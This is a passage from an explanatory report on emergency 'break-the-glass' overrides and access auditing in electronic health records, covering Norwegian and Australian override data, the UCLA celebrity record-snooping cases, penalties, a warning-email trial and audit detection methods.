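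These counts are old, and hospitals have changed their systems since. Hystad returned to the subject in 2014, surveying clinical users and system managers over several rounds. He still found that overrides were used extensively and that the logs were long and nobody followed them up systematically.

### Australia's unnoticed overrides

My Health Record is a national summary of each patient's health information. By default, any registered provider involved in a patient's care can open it. *Formal Verification of Access Control Model for My Health Record System* (2020) describes how patients can change this by listing a provider as General, Restricted or Revoked. Despite the name, a Restricted provider has all the access of a General one and more.

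The law permits an emergency override when there is a serious threat to public health or safety, or when there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety and getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable.

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reported in 2019 that monthly overrides had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. During that time the government changed the system from opt-in to opt-out, which greatly increased the number of records. Overrides were still only about 0.1% of all accesses.

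The OAIC counts 6,557 overrides in 2022, or about 546 a month, which is more than two and a half times the figure for March 2019. Providers may have been using the system more. Without the total number of accesses for 2022, we can't tell whether overrides made up a larger share of them.

#### What 8.2% measured

The audit found that only 8.2% of the overrides involved a record on which the patient had set access controls. ANAO described this as the share of cases in which staff used the function "as intended", and press reports repeated the phrase. This wording could mislead readers into concluding that the other 92% were abuses.

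The auditors measured whether there was an access restriction to override, not whether the emergency was real. Suppose a doctor treating an unconscious stranger uses the emergency function as a precaution, but the patient never set an access code. The override was unnecessary because normal access would have shown her the same documents, even though the emergency was real. Someone who overrides a neighbour's access code out of curiosity, however, counts toward the 8.2%, although the function was not intended for that.

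The Australian Digital Health Agency, which operates the system, notes in its *Implementation scope for ANAO recommendations* that staff cannot tell beforehand whether a patient has hidden documents. A careful doctor might therefore override just in case. The agency still requires a justification for the other 92%.

By June 2019, patients had set access codes on only about 0.1% of records. If staff had used the override on records at random, about 0.1% of overrides would have involved a code, far below the actual 8.2%. Some staff evidently did use the override because they ran into a lock. The auditors concluded only that providers needed more training.

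The auditors were more worried about what happened after an override. The agency wrote to the provider about every override, but some providers never replied, so it could not be sure that their overrides were proper. Some of the replies it did receive pointed to possible breaches of the law. At the time of the audit, neither the agency nor the providers had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

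#### Asking the providers

In 2023, the regulator, OAIC, surveyed 150 general practice clinics and 150 retail pharmacies that had used the override at least once in 2022, according to the agency's logs. Of the 300, 272 answered at least some of the questions. OAIC published the results in 2024.

One question was about how often the organisation had used the override in 2022. Of the 222 that answered, 145 (65%) said they had not used it. They could have answered "I don't know", so apparently many of them believed there had been no overrides. Only 37 gave an accurate number.

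Some of this may have innocent explanations. The person who filled in the survey may not have been the person who used the override, and the survey took place months after the end of the year it covered. Clinical software presents the function in different ways, sometimes as a checkbox or a menu item, so staff could use it without realising. Even so, managers can't have reviewed overrides they didn't know about.

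The answers about supervision were equally poor. Only 28% of respondents said they recorded each override, and all but one of these sets of records seemed incomplete when OAIC compared them with the agency's logs. Fewer than 13% reviewed the system's access logs, and more than half of those had no schedule for doing so. Even among 89 organisations with a policy on keeping records of overrides, almost half kept none.

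The most common reason organisations gave for using the override, cited by 95 respondents, was a serious threat to a patient whose consent they could not practicably obtain. But 65 said that the patient had consented, which gave them another lawful basis for access, so they didn't need the emergency function. Fourteen respondents, or 5%, gave only unauthorised reasons, such as training staff, updating a record without the patient's consent or checking the health information of their own employees.

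The 5% may well be too low, since an organisation cannot report the misuse of an override that it doesn't know about. The sample also leaves out public hospitals, which the regulator has no power to assess under the same law. The clinics and pharmacies made 2,443 of the 6,557 overrides in 2022, or 37%. (OAIC prints 24%, which is the share of the pharmacies alone.)

### How a frequent override stops carrying information

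The two countries' figures, shown side by side below, are only roughly comparable because they come from different kinds of record system.

| System and override | Uses per month | Share of all accesses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Norwegian hospitals, routine override | 54,096 | 17% | Hystad |
| Eight Norwegian hospitals, emergency override | 67 | About 0.02% | Hystad |
| My Health Record, March 2019 | 205 | About 0.1% | ANAO |
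| My Health Record, 2022 average | About 546 | Not known | OAIC |

A reviewer wants an override to mark out the accesses that need attention. How well it does this depends on how often honest staff use it. Let q be the share of accesses that are improper, and let f be the share of proper accesses that involve an override. Assume also that every improper access involves one, which is the best possible case for the reviewer. The chance that a particular override is improper is then:

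q / (q + (1 − q)f)

Suppose that one access in 10,000 is an improper override. If honest staff override 17% of the time, as in Norway, about one override in 1,700 is improper. If they override 0.1% of the time, about one in eleven is, even though the rate of misuse is the same. A reviewer can reasonably be asked to check eleven overrides to find one problem, but hardly 1,700.

In practice the odds are worse, because a great deal of snooping takes place under standing access and never triggers an override.

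Staff also treat the prompt differently when they see it often. Our nurse probably reads the warning the first time, but by the fortieth time that week she knows which reason is at the top of the list and where to click. She no longer stops to think, and a reviewer can't learn much from the reason she selects about why she opened the record.

Røstad and Edsberg suggest using the log to find where the access rules need to change. If staff give the same informative reason thousands of times, the need is normal and the hospital can write a rule for it. In the terms used above, the rule moves those pairs from G to N. According to the University of Waterloo notes, the researchers also wanted fewer people to have the routine override, because so many had it without needing it.

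The drawback of moving access from G to N is that nobody will flag that access any more. A hospital that gives every doctor access to every record will have no overrides, but it will have no useful warnings either. The new rule therefore needs to follow the patient's care as closely as possible. For example, a rule could give the receiving ward access as soon as the emergency department books a bed there, so our nurse would not have needed to break the glass.

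Having separate routine and emergency overrides also makes review more manageable. In the Norwegian hospitals, staff used the routine override for so much ordinary work that emergency overrides stayed rare. There were 67 emergency overrides in the month, so reviewing them all at half an hour each would take about 34 hours.

Even when overrides are rare, they may go unreviewed. In My Health Record, they were a tiny fraction of accesses and the operator automatically received a notice of each one, but most of the organisations responsible still failed to keep track of them.

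### Whether every employee's record should carry the prompt

Hospital employees are often patients at the hospital where they work, and colleagues who can open the record system may be curious about them. Some hospitals therefore put a break-the-glass prompt on every employee's record, so that even a clinician who would normally have access must give a reason before opening it.

In 2025 the American Medical Association, the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, argued against applying the break-the-glass prompt to all employee records. HIPAA's technical safeguards don't require it, so the choice depends on whether the prompt does more good than harm.

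There is a reasonable case for a universal prompt. It appears at the moment of temptation, when a reminder is most likely to work. It also applies to everyone, so an employee with a sensitive condition doesn't have to draw attention to it by asking for special protection. The risk to employees is real, since the Australian survey found that some organisations used the emergency override to check on their own staff. This also counts somewhat against the prompt, because the people involved saw an override procedure and went ahead anyway.

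The main difficulty is how often the prompt appears. If a hospital has 10,000 employees who each make five visits a year as patients, and six staff members open the record at each visit, the prompt appears 300,000 times a year, or more than 800 times a day. Nearly all of those staff members are treating the employee, so they would learn to click through the prompt, and might then do so on records where it matters more.

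A prompt can also deter people from opening records they ought to read. Hystad cites two Norwegian surveys about logging. In one, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would record it. In the other, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed professionally. The surveys asked about logs in general, not prompts, but a screen that reminds a doctor of the log could easily have a similar effect. The employee being treated might then get worse care than other patients.

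A narrower rule avoids most of this. The system can check whether the user has a link to the employee's treatment, as DIPS does for any patient, and show the prompt only if it finds none. The employee's own surgeon then sees no warning, while a colleague from another department does. If the treatment links are accurate, prompting every user adds little except extra clicks. A hospital with Norway's problem would have to fix its ordinary rules first.

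### Logs that patients can read

Patients are in some ways the best reviewers of access to their own records, because a patient will recognise the name of a nurse who lives next door, while a hospital privacy officer won't know that the two are neighbours.

Several health systems give patients this view. The health audit log standard from ASTM, a standards organisation, states that patients have a right to know who opened their information and what they did with it. *Patient Use and Experience With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* explains that Norwegian patients have a right to know who has opened their records. The *Patient records* page on Helsenorge, Norway's national health portal, shows them a list of the hospital employees who did so. Australians can also look up an access history, but according to ANAO it lists provider organisations, so a patient can see that a hospital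 opened her record but not which employee did.

Even a list of names can puzzle patients, because many of the people who handle their care never meet them, such as the pharmacist who checks a prescription or the doctor who reads a scan. Someone whose name is unfamiliar may therefore have had a proper reason to open the record, and the patient has to ask the hospital to find out. Showing the stated reason next to the name would help if staff had written something more useful than the first reason on a preset list.

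Many patients are unsure whether anyone has seen health records they did not want to share. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* covers 6,157 patients in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden. About 11% said someone had seen such records, and the share who were unsure ranged from 15% in Norway to 31% in Sweden. The question could include relatives as well as staff, so the answers don't measure improper access by hospitals.

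Patients would need less effort to read an alert for each override than to check a log. Alerts seem practical in Australia, where there were 6,557 overrides in 2022 and more than 23 million records, so most patients would never receive one. However, patients have to turn alerts on before the override happens. In the Norwegian hospitals, alerting patients to every override would have produced more than 54,000 messages in a month, nearly all of them probably about ordinary care.

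## What the celebrity-record snooping cases showed

In the 2000s, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) hospitals in effect ran a trust-plus-audit regime. Clinical, billing and admissions staff could open records well beyond their own patients'. They signed a promise to open only what their duties required, and UCLA told them that their password was their signature. Many still looked up famous patients. It took an actress's suspicion and the work of a newspaper and a state regulator to establish how many had done so.

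### Early warnings

UCLA had known about snooping since at least 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Snooping in records has a history at UCLA*. A former hospital assistant told the paper that UCLA fired him and several colleagues that year for looking up records on one another and on celebrities such as Tom Cruise. He said his motive was "just boredom" on the night shift. A former colleague said that in 2001 a nurse read the singer Mariah Carey's psychiatric records and then asked her for an autograph. UCLA dismissed the nurse.

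The victims also included staff. James Tenney, an administrative assistant, came back from leave in 2003 and thought his supervisor knew too much about his health. He asked for a printout of everyone who had opened his record, which listed his supervisor and a senior doctor. According to their union, both were responsible for training employees in the new federal privacy law. UCLA confirmed in 2004 that both had opened the record improperly, but the supervisor stayed in her job for more than a year after Tenney complained. The log had worked, but the hospital was slow to act on it.

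### Britney Spears in 2005

In September 2005 the singer Britney Spears gave birth at UCLA's Santa Monica hospital, which registered her under an alias. State inspectors later reported that employees went to their computers "within minutes" of her arrival. The Los Angeles Times article *Doctors got off lighter in records case* reports that five doctors and 19 other employees opened her records and her son's without justification over three days. Six more people looked from UCLA's main hospital in Westwood, where she was not a patient. All of the employees had taken privacy training and signed confidentiality agreements, so ignorance of the rules does not explain much of the snooping.

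### Farrah Fawcett's test

The actress Farrah Fawcett, known for the 1970s television series *Charlie's Angels*, learned in September 2006 that she had cancer. UCLA treated her under an alias, but the National Enquirer, a tabloid, kept publishing stories about her treatment, often within days of a visit. UCLA's chief privacy officer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fawcett's cancer file breached* that UCLA was monitoring access to some of her records during this time and found no breach.

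When her cancer returned in May 2007, Fawcett tested whether UCLA was leaking her medical information. She said in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Farrah Fawcett* that she agreed with her doctor to keep the news between them and told almost none of her relatives and friends, so that any leak would point to UCLA. The Enquirer published the story about four days later. This did not prove that UCLA was the source, since she had told a few people, but it persuaded UCLA to search record systems it had not been monitoring. UCLA found that an employee with no part in Fawcett's care had opened her records more often than her own doctors had.

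The employee was Lawanda Jackson, an administrative specialist. For months UCLA refused to tell Fawcett her name, and Fawcett recalled a senior official saying that the hospital had a responsibility to protect its employees. UCLA found no evidence that Jackson had sold anything, but the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-worker indicted in celebrity patient leaks* reports that officials later admitted they had checked only her e-mails and phone calls from work. They did not refer the case to the police or the state. UCLA Health maintains that this decision was consistent with state law and its investigation's findings.

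The newspaper says Jackson resigned from UCLA that July as the hospital moved to fire her, but the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California's *Former UCLA Hospital Employee Indicted for Selling Information from Celebrities' Medical Files* (2008) says UCLA fired her on 21 May.

The hospital had missed several earlier chances to stop Jackson. In 2004 she opened a fellow employee's file and received only "written counseling", according to *13 more involved in file breach* (Ruth, 2008). That autumn, representatives of two celebrities complained that details of the celebrities' hospital stays had reached the press, and the state later found that she had opened both patients' records.

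Jackson was also hard to find in the log because she usually used her supervisor's password, so the system recorded the supervisor's account. Investigators had to trace the accesses to her through the workstation where they took place. A log reliably records which account was used, which identifies the person only if people keep their passwords to themselves.

### Britney Spears again, in 2008

On 31 January 2008 Spears entered UCLA's psychiatric hospital. That morning the privacy officer e-mailed all employees to remind them that they could open records only for work and could be fired for doing otherwise. (A later section covers a controlled trial of such warnings.) She told the Los Angeles Times for *Hospital to punish snooping on Spears* that her staff also audited access to Spears's records continuously from the minute Spears arrived. Even so, nine doctors and 14 other employees opened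 Spears's records.

Most of them did not find what they were presumably looking for. The psychiatric hospital blocked access to its files for anyone without the right credentials, so they found only older records from Spears's other treatment at UCLA. This is about the closest thing to a direct comparison of restraint and restriction in these cases. For the same patient in the same week, warnings and audits failed to protect the general records, while the block protected most of the psychiatric ones.

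The block left a gap because UCLA's patient index let any employee find out whether a person was, or had ever been, a patient anywhere in its health system, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2008). Someone in a psychiatric hospital may want to keep even that private.

UCLA's own figures for the two Spears episodes show how the penalties differed. Those for 2008 were provisional, because some employees were still appealing.

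| Episode | Doctors | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, birth of her son | 5, all disciplined and fined | 25, of whom UCLA suspended 21 and fired 4 |
| 2008, psychiatric admission | 9, all suspended | 14, all of whom were dismissed, resigned or retired |

Across both episodes, 18 employees who were not doctors lost or left their jobs, and no doctor did. UCLA explained that a body of fellow doctors oversees doctors, while other employees answer to the human resources department. David Feinberg, chief executive of the hospital system, acknowledged that it had historically treated doctors more leniently.

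### A count that kept growing

The newspaper broke the Spears story in March 2008, and the California Department of Public Health opened an investigation. The department issued six reports over the next seven months, and the numbers rose with each further search.

UCLA at first linked Jackson to 61 patients. When the department asked it to check who else had opened those records, UCLA found 13 more people, from physicians to a volunteer, who had looked at Spears's. By August the department had found that Jackson opened the records of 939 patients "without any legitimate reason" between April 2003 and May 2007. It had also implicated 127 workers in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA hospital scandal grows*. In three of the new cases, two nurses and an emergency room technician opened the record of a "well-known individual" in mid-April 2008, after UCLA had told staff it was cracking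 down. UCLA fired one nurse and warned the other two employees.

Health Imaging's *More than 1,000 UCLA patient records improperly accessed* gives the final count, in October 2008, as 1,041 patients affected since 2003 and 165 employees. UCLA said the latest increase came from breaches it had found in an internal audit and disclosed voluntarily, according to California Healthline's *State Concludes Investigation of Privacy Lapses at UCLA Hospitals*.

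Health Imaging describes the 165 as employees whom UCLA had disciplined, which is probably too strong. The August figure of 127 covered everyone the state had implicated, and only 24 of the 59 people the state had just added still worked at UCLA. Jackson alone accounts for 939 of the 1,041 patients, or about 90%. Most of the other employees seem to have looked at the records of a few famous patients. UCLA therefore needed different remedies for the one person who browsed for years and the many who each gave in to curiosity about someone in the news.

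### New laws and the first penalties

California responded with two laws, by Senator Elaine Alquist and Assemblyman Dave Jones, which took effect on 1 January 2009. As the bills stood in August 2008, health workers who unlawfully viewed records would face fines of $1,000 to $250,000, and hospitals would face $25,000 to $250,000.

The law requires the hospital to prevent unauthorised access, not merely punish it. The state can fine a hospital up to $25,000 for each patient affected and up to $17,500 for each further access to that patient's information. The California Department of Public Health's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2010) quotes these amounts in its account of a new breach at UCLA. In June and July 2009, two UCLA employees and two workers at a billing contractor opened the record of a patient who had died. The department does not name the patient, but press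 sources said it was Michael Jackson.

The state fined UCLA $95,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA hospitals to pay $865,500 for breaches of celebrities' privacy*. The four people made five accesses in total, for which the legal maximum is $25,000 + 4 × $17,500 = $95,000. The state appears to have fined UCLA the maximum, even though UCLA had reported the breach itself and all four people had lost their jobs.

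Two former employees also faced criminal charges. Lawanda Jackson pleaded guilty in December 2008 to violating the federal medical privacy law for commercial purposes. Prosecutors alleged that the Enquirer had paid her at least $4,600 through cheques to her husband. She died of cancer in March 2009, before sentencing. ProPublica reports that Huping Zhou pleaded guilty in January 2010 to four counts of illegally reading records, mostly of celebrities and other prominent patients, and received four months in federal prison.

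### What the federal settlement alleged

In June 2009 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began investigating complaints made on behalf of two celebrity patients. It settled with UCLA in July 2011 for $865,500.

The settlement is a contract and not a judgment. Its text, reproduced in *A HIPAA Corrective Action Agreement between DHHS and the University of California* (2011), lists what the investigations "indicated", then states that UCLA admits no liability and that HHS does not concede UCLA's innocence. There are five allegations:

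- Numerous employees repeatedly looked at patients' electronic records without a permissible reason, in the autumn of 2005 and again from 31 January to 2 February 2008.
- An employee in the nursing director's office did the same to many patients between 2005 and 2008.
- UCLA did not provide necessary privacy and security training to all its staff, or did not document it.
- UCLA did not apply appropriate sanctions to employees who looked at records improperly, or did not document them.
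- Until 2009, UCLA's security measures did not reduce the risk of improper access to a reasonable level.

The agreement names nobody, although the newspaper suggested that the employee in the nursing office might be Jackson. In its allegation about sanctions, HHS can hardly have meant that UCLA punished no one, because UCLA had suspended 21 people and fired four over the 2005 births records. Jackson's counselling in 2004 is the kind of response HHS objected to, but it falls just outside the period. The agreement leaves open whether UCLA failed to punish people or only failed to keep a record of punishing them.

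Some of this has stronger support than a settlement. State inspectors made findings about individual breaches, and Feinberg said publicly in 2008 that UCLA "should have detected the violations by Ms. Jackson years ago".

HHS's *Resolution Agreement* required UCLA to adopt privacy and security policies that HHS approved, train its staff regularly, punish offenders and accept an independent monitor for three years. UCLA also had to submit an implementation report and annual reports, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *HHS Announces $865,500 Settlement with UCLA Health System for HIPAA Violations* (2011). Apart from whatever the new policies contained, these measures give staff more reason not to open a record but don't prevent them from opening it.

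### Whether anyone broke the glass

The snooping at UCLA before it asked every user for a reason mostly tests standing access with audit, in which the system never refuses the user and so there is nothing to override. It should not be read as a failure of break-the-glass access. In April 2008 a spokeswoman said that some of UCLA's systems asked users to state their role in the patient's care, others warned them that UCLA would track improper access, and some did neither. UCLA was about to introduce a system that asked every user for a reason, and by 2009 it said that it required one.

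Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, a competitor in Los Angeles, had stricter controls than UCLA. According to its spokesman, only certain employees could open the records of high-profile patients, a warning appeared on the screen, and real-time alerts flagged improper access to some records. UCLA audited 72 high-profile patients' records every day, while Cedars-Sinai reviewed ten times as many. Cedars-Sinai still dismissed three or four workers a year for trying to open these records. Warnings evidently do not deter everyone, even when workers risk dismissal, but the access restriction at Cedars-Sinai could stop some of those who ignored the warning.

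### The case for the logs

On a more favourable reading of these events, the logs worked. UCLA used them to identify dozens of people by name, including which screens they had viewed and for how long. Using workstation records as well, investigators traced even the accesses that Jackson made under someone else's password. Employees lost their jobs, and one went to prison. A spokeswoman for the California Hospital Association hoped that after such penalties people would think twice, and "maybe they won't peek as often".

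The numbers offer some support for this reading, and penalties and better auditing may well have had an effect. UCLA counted 30 snoopers in Spears's records in 2005 and 23 in 2008, even though Feinberg called the attention in 2008 unprecedented, with helicopters overhead and photographers at every entrance. In 2009, when a far more famous patient had just died, the state report lists four. UCLA put the first of them on leave within about two weeks of the earliest access, whereas Jackson had browsed records for four years.

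But the three events differ too much for the decline to prove it. The patients stayed in different hospitals for different lengths of time, and the 2009 event involved no patient on a ward. The first two counts are also minimums, because later searches kept finding more people.

A stronger objection is that UCLA caught the snooping too late. Most of Jackson's accesses sat in its logs for years before anyone connected them to her, and the search began only after Fawcett complained. By the time UCLA identified Jackson, Fawcett could not get her privacy back, because her son and closest friends had already learned from the Enquirer that her cancer had returned.

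### Three other hospitals

Prompt, uniform penalties don't solve the problem of broad access. After the actor George Clooney was treated at Palisades Medical Center in New Jersey following a motorcycle accident, 27 of its workers looked at his records. In October 2007 the hospital suspended all 27 for a month without pay, according to the Los Angeles Times. The after-the-fact review worked more or less as intended, but the case also shows how many people could open the record of a man most of them presumably were not treating.

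In 2009, California fined Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Bellflower $250,000 for failing to protect the privacy of Nadya Suleman, who had given birth to octuplets. The new law requires hospitals to prevent snooping, so firing the employees who snooped does not meet that duty. The hospitals' association had objected to this in 2008, worried that hospitals would have to pay for the actions of rogue employees even after taking every appropriate step.

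In 2019, the Dutch data protection authority went further and fined HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, €460,000 for inadequate safeguards after dozens of employees had opened a reality television star's record. The authority objected that the hospital did not check its access logs regularly enough or require a second proof of identity at login. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000. On this view, a hospital that rarely checks its access logs has broken the law even before it knows whether anyone has snooped.

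### The nurse who could not prove it

All of these hospitals could at least find out who had looked at a record, but the hospital in *I v. Finland* (European Court of Human Rights, 2008) could not. The applicant was a nurse with HIV who worked at the hospital that treated her. In 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues had read her file, which staff could then open freely. The hospital later limited access to staff of the clinic treating her and registered her under a false name.

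She asked the authorities to establish who had read the file. The hospital said that its system showed only the five most recent consultations, by department rather than by person, and deleted those once the file went back to the archive. She sued for compensation and lost, because she could not prove that anyone had opened her file unlawfully.

The court held that Finland had violated her right to respect for her private life. Finland had argued in effect that its law already protected her, since it made records confidential and let victims claim damages. The court ruled that a right to compensation afterwards was not enough, and that the state had to give practical and effective protection against unauthorised access.

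The judgment probably doesn't rule out break-the-glass access, although a duty to prevent all unauthorised access would do so if taken literally, because any override can be misused. The court noted that the nurse would have been in a better position if the hospital had either limited access to the staff treating her or kept a log of everyone who opened the file. An override with a complete log differs from the hospital's register, which was open to everyone and kept no lasting record of who had read it. But the judgment does count against a hospital that leaves records open and relies on its disciplinary procedure.

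The hospitals' controls failed at different points in the seven steps set out at the start. The snoopers were all insiders, so the failures were in how the hospitals granted, logged and reviewed access.

| Case | Grant | Log | Review with consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spears, UCLA | Too broad for general records; narrow for psychiatric ones | Identified the users | Prompt in 2008, but lighter for doctors |
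| Fawcett and Jackson, UCLA | Too broad | Showed the wrong user when Jackson borrowed a password | Missed her until Fawcett complained; only counselling in 2004 |
| Clooney, Palisades | Too broad | Identified the users | Prompt and uniform |
| Suleman, Kaiser | Protection inadequate, according to the state | No failure alleged here | The state fined the hospital |
| HagaZiekenhuis | Login needed only one proof of identity | Existed | Checks too infrequent |
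| *I v. Finland* | Open to all staff | Almost useless | Impossible without a log |

### Why famous patients cannot give a rate

These cases cannot show how often hospital staff snoop, because fame increases both the number of people who look and the chance that somebody catches them. UCLA audited the records of its 72 high-profile patients every day. In March 2024, the mere suspicion that staff at the London Clinic had tried to open the Princess of Wales's records made headlines around the world.

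Recorded cases can greatly overstate celebrities' share of snooping if hospitals detect snooping on famous patients more often. Consider a hypothetical hospital that detects 90% of snooping on famous patients and 1% of snooping on everyone else. In a year it catches 50 improper accesses to famous patients' records and 10 to ordinary patients' records, so celebrities account for five-sixths of its recorded cases. The true numbers would be about 56 and 1,000, making the celebrities' share only about 5%. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the recorded cases are compatible with almost any amount of snooping on ordinary patients.

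Snooping on ordinary patients also seems common enough to matter. Of the first 61 patients whose records Jackson opened, 29 were not high-profile, according to the ABA Journal's *Celebrity Medical Files Breached at UCLA*. Those 29 might never have learned of it if a famous patient had not complained. DOTmed lists California fines over a radiology technician who opened 204 patients' records and 17 security guards who opened 33 patients' records. At another hospital, four employees opened the record of a woman found dead in its stairwell, most of them out of curiosity, according to the California Health Report's *Department of Public Health Fines Hospitals and Clinics Millions For Patient Privacy* (2018).

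Official counts depend on where inspectors look, so they don't solve the problem. Truthdig's *The Consequences for Violating Patient Privacy in California* reports that one hospital in Rancho Mirage had 278 privacy citations, the most in the state, mostly for minor errors. Several of the best-known hospitals in Los Angeles had no citations, even though they had publicly acknowledged significant breaches.

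The motives may also differ. Park Nicollet, a clinic group in Minnesota, said in July 2007 that it had suspended more than 100 workers that year, mostly for looking at the records of relatives or friends. These workers already know the patient and have no need to sell anything to a tabloid, so press coverage won't reveal the access.

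## When after-the-fact review detects and deters misuse

Warnings and audits did not stop 23 UCLA employees from opening Britney Spears's records in 2008. At another American hospital ten years later, only 2% of employees who received a short email after snooping did it again. Both hospitals kept logs and could punish employees. An important difference was that those who received the email had reason to expect the hospital to notice if they snooped again.

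### What it takes to deter someone

Suppose our nurse is tempted to open her neighbour's file. If she is purely self-interested, she weighs what she would gain against what she might lose. Let b be the benefit of looking, F the penalty, and p the chance, as she sees it, that the hospital will catch and punish her. She refrains when:

p × F > b

Suppose satisfying her curiosity is worth $20 to her, and losing her job would cost her $20,000. She refrains if she thinks p is above 20/20,000, or 0.1%. If a newspaper offers her $5,000 for the file, she refrains only if she thinks p is above 25%. A hospital can therefore easily deter curious staff and still fail to deter someone who has a buyer for the file.

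The condition matters only for people whose restraint depends on the consequences. (Whether penalties can move an AI agent at all is a separate question.)

The idea comes from the economics of crime. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime and punishment to hospitals that audit their employees. In its model, the employee's expected payoff is p(A − x) + (1 − p)U, where U is her gain if nobody audits the access, A is her gain if somebody does, and x is the punishment. If she gains the same amount b either way, this simplifies to b − px, which is negative exactly when the condition above holds.

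The chance p depends on four things. The system has to log the access under her name, someone has to review the entry, the reviewer has to recognise it as improper, and the hospital has to act. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, then:

p = logged × reviewed × recognised × acted on

Suppose these are 99%, 1%, 50% and 80%. Then p is about 0.4%, which is enough to deter the curious nurse but far too low to deter the one who has a buyer for the records. If the hospital perfects its log, its investigators' judgment and its disciplinary process but reviews only one access in a hundred, p rises only to 1%, because the product can't exceed its smallest factor. The Finnish hospital failed at the first step, and many of the Australian clinics failed at the second.

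A hospital can also raise the penalty, since doubling F in the formula works as well as doubling p. But Blocki and colleagues include a cost for severity in their model, because high fines can make employees fearful and less productive. Managers may also hesitate to impose a very heavy penalty, which lowers the last of the four factors.

The nurse's decision depends on how likely she thinks she is to be caught, which may be far from the true likelihood. A hospital that audits thoroughly but never tells anyone will catch people without deterring them. If it announces audits but doesn't carry them out, it may deter people until they notice that nothing happens.

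### A warning on the same night

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested what happens when employees learn immediately that the hospital has noticed their unauthorized access. Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees for opening the record of a patient they were not treating and had no permission to look up.

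That night, the hospital emailed 219 of them to say that it had identified them as opening a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined everyone it had identified, but only after the trial was over.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
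| Further improper accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Of these, to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |
| Average improper accesses per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

Employees who received the warning were about 95% less likely to repeat the offence than those who did not. In the unwarned group, 27% of the further accesses came within ten days of the first, but 17% came more than 90 days later, so the misuse did not simply stop on its own.

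The trial measures the effect of a prompt, personal warning after detection, not the effect of having a log. The hospital logged and monitored both groups, and all 444 employees had already opened a record improperly under that system. The log may have deterred other staff, but the trial could not measure that. The email probably raised the recipient's estimate of p in the condition above sharply, because it proved that a person or software had noticed the improper access. UCLA's 2008 message went to everybody in advance, so it gave recipients no such proof.

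The result comes from one hospital, and Culbertson worked at Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The paper describes the trial as nonrandomized, but its methods section states that the hospital randomly selected the employees it warned. If the selection was not random, the two groups may have differed from the start, although only a very large difference could explain 2% against 40%. The methods section also describes a statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which are unrelated to the trial. That sentence presumably came from another paper, which suggests careless editing.

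Of the 326 repeats, 313 (96%) involved the same patient as the first offence. Many of these employees may have been following the progress of a relative or friend, which the hospital's policy forbade without written authorisation. The trial therefore shows mainly that a warning stops people from going back to a record they have already opened. The other 13 repeats were all by employees who had received no warning. This suggests that warnings also deter people from opening other patients' records, but the number is small, and a handful of people could account for all 13.

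The hospital later verified that every access in the trial was a real breach. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the trial doesn't show how many innocent employees would get warning emails if such a system sent them before anyone had checked.

### Samples, rules and unusual behaviour

Before a hospital can warn anyone, it has to find the improper accesses among the proper ones. The simplest method is to check a random sample. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee make about 1.8 million accesses to the record system on a workday, according to *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018). If reviewers checked 500 of these at random, each access would have a 1 in 3,600 chance of being checked. Random sampling can give a fair estimate of how common misuse is, but it is a poor way to catch the people responsible.

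Most hospitals therefore look for suspicious combinations of employee and patient. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes how the privacy office of a North Carolina hospital system uses software that links personnel data with activity reports from the record system to identify employees who open the records of co-workers, family members, neighbours or VIPs.

Rules like these are easy to understand and target the kinds of curiosity that hospitals know about, but they also flag a great deal of ordinary work. A nurse called Smith at a large hospital, for example, will treat many patients called Smith. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) counted the alerts that four such rules produced at Vanderbilt over 56 working days in 2017. On an average day, 197 accesses triggered an alert only because the employee and patient had the same last name,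 and another 140 only because they lived within half a mile of each other.

The rules also miss some improper lookups. If our nurse looks up her former husband's new partner, who has a different surname and lives across town, no rule on the list applies. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that such rules seem logical, but that researchers had done little to find out whether they identify inappropriate behaviour.

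Anomaly detection software learns what normal use looks like and flags departures from it, such as a user who opens far more records than usual, so it doesn't need a list of suspicious relationships. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (2021), Yeng, Nweke and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of this approach and then tested nine machine-learning methods on simulated hospital logs. The logs covered a year of activity by 53 employees and contained 281,886 entries, of which 1,145 were malicious. The researchers grouped the entries by user and day, so the software assessed each user's activity one day at a time.

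Two measures of such software are recall, the share of real cases it flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the first stage of one test, the software had to separate normal days from abnormal ones, which included both attacks and legitimate emergency overrides. The method with the best recall found 97.7% of the abnormal days, but its precision was only 25%. Another method, a random forest, found 93.4% with a precision of 66%. The test data contained 347 abnormal days, so the first method would have raised roughly 1,000 false flags. The random forest would have raised fewer than 200 but missed about 15 more abnormal days.

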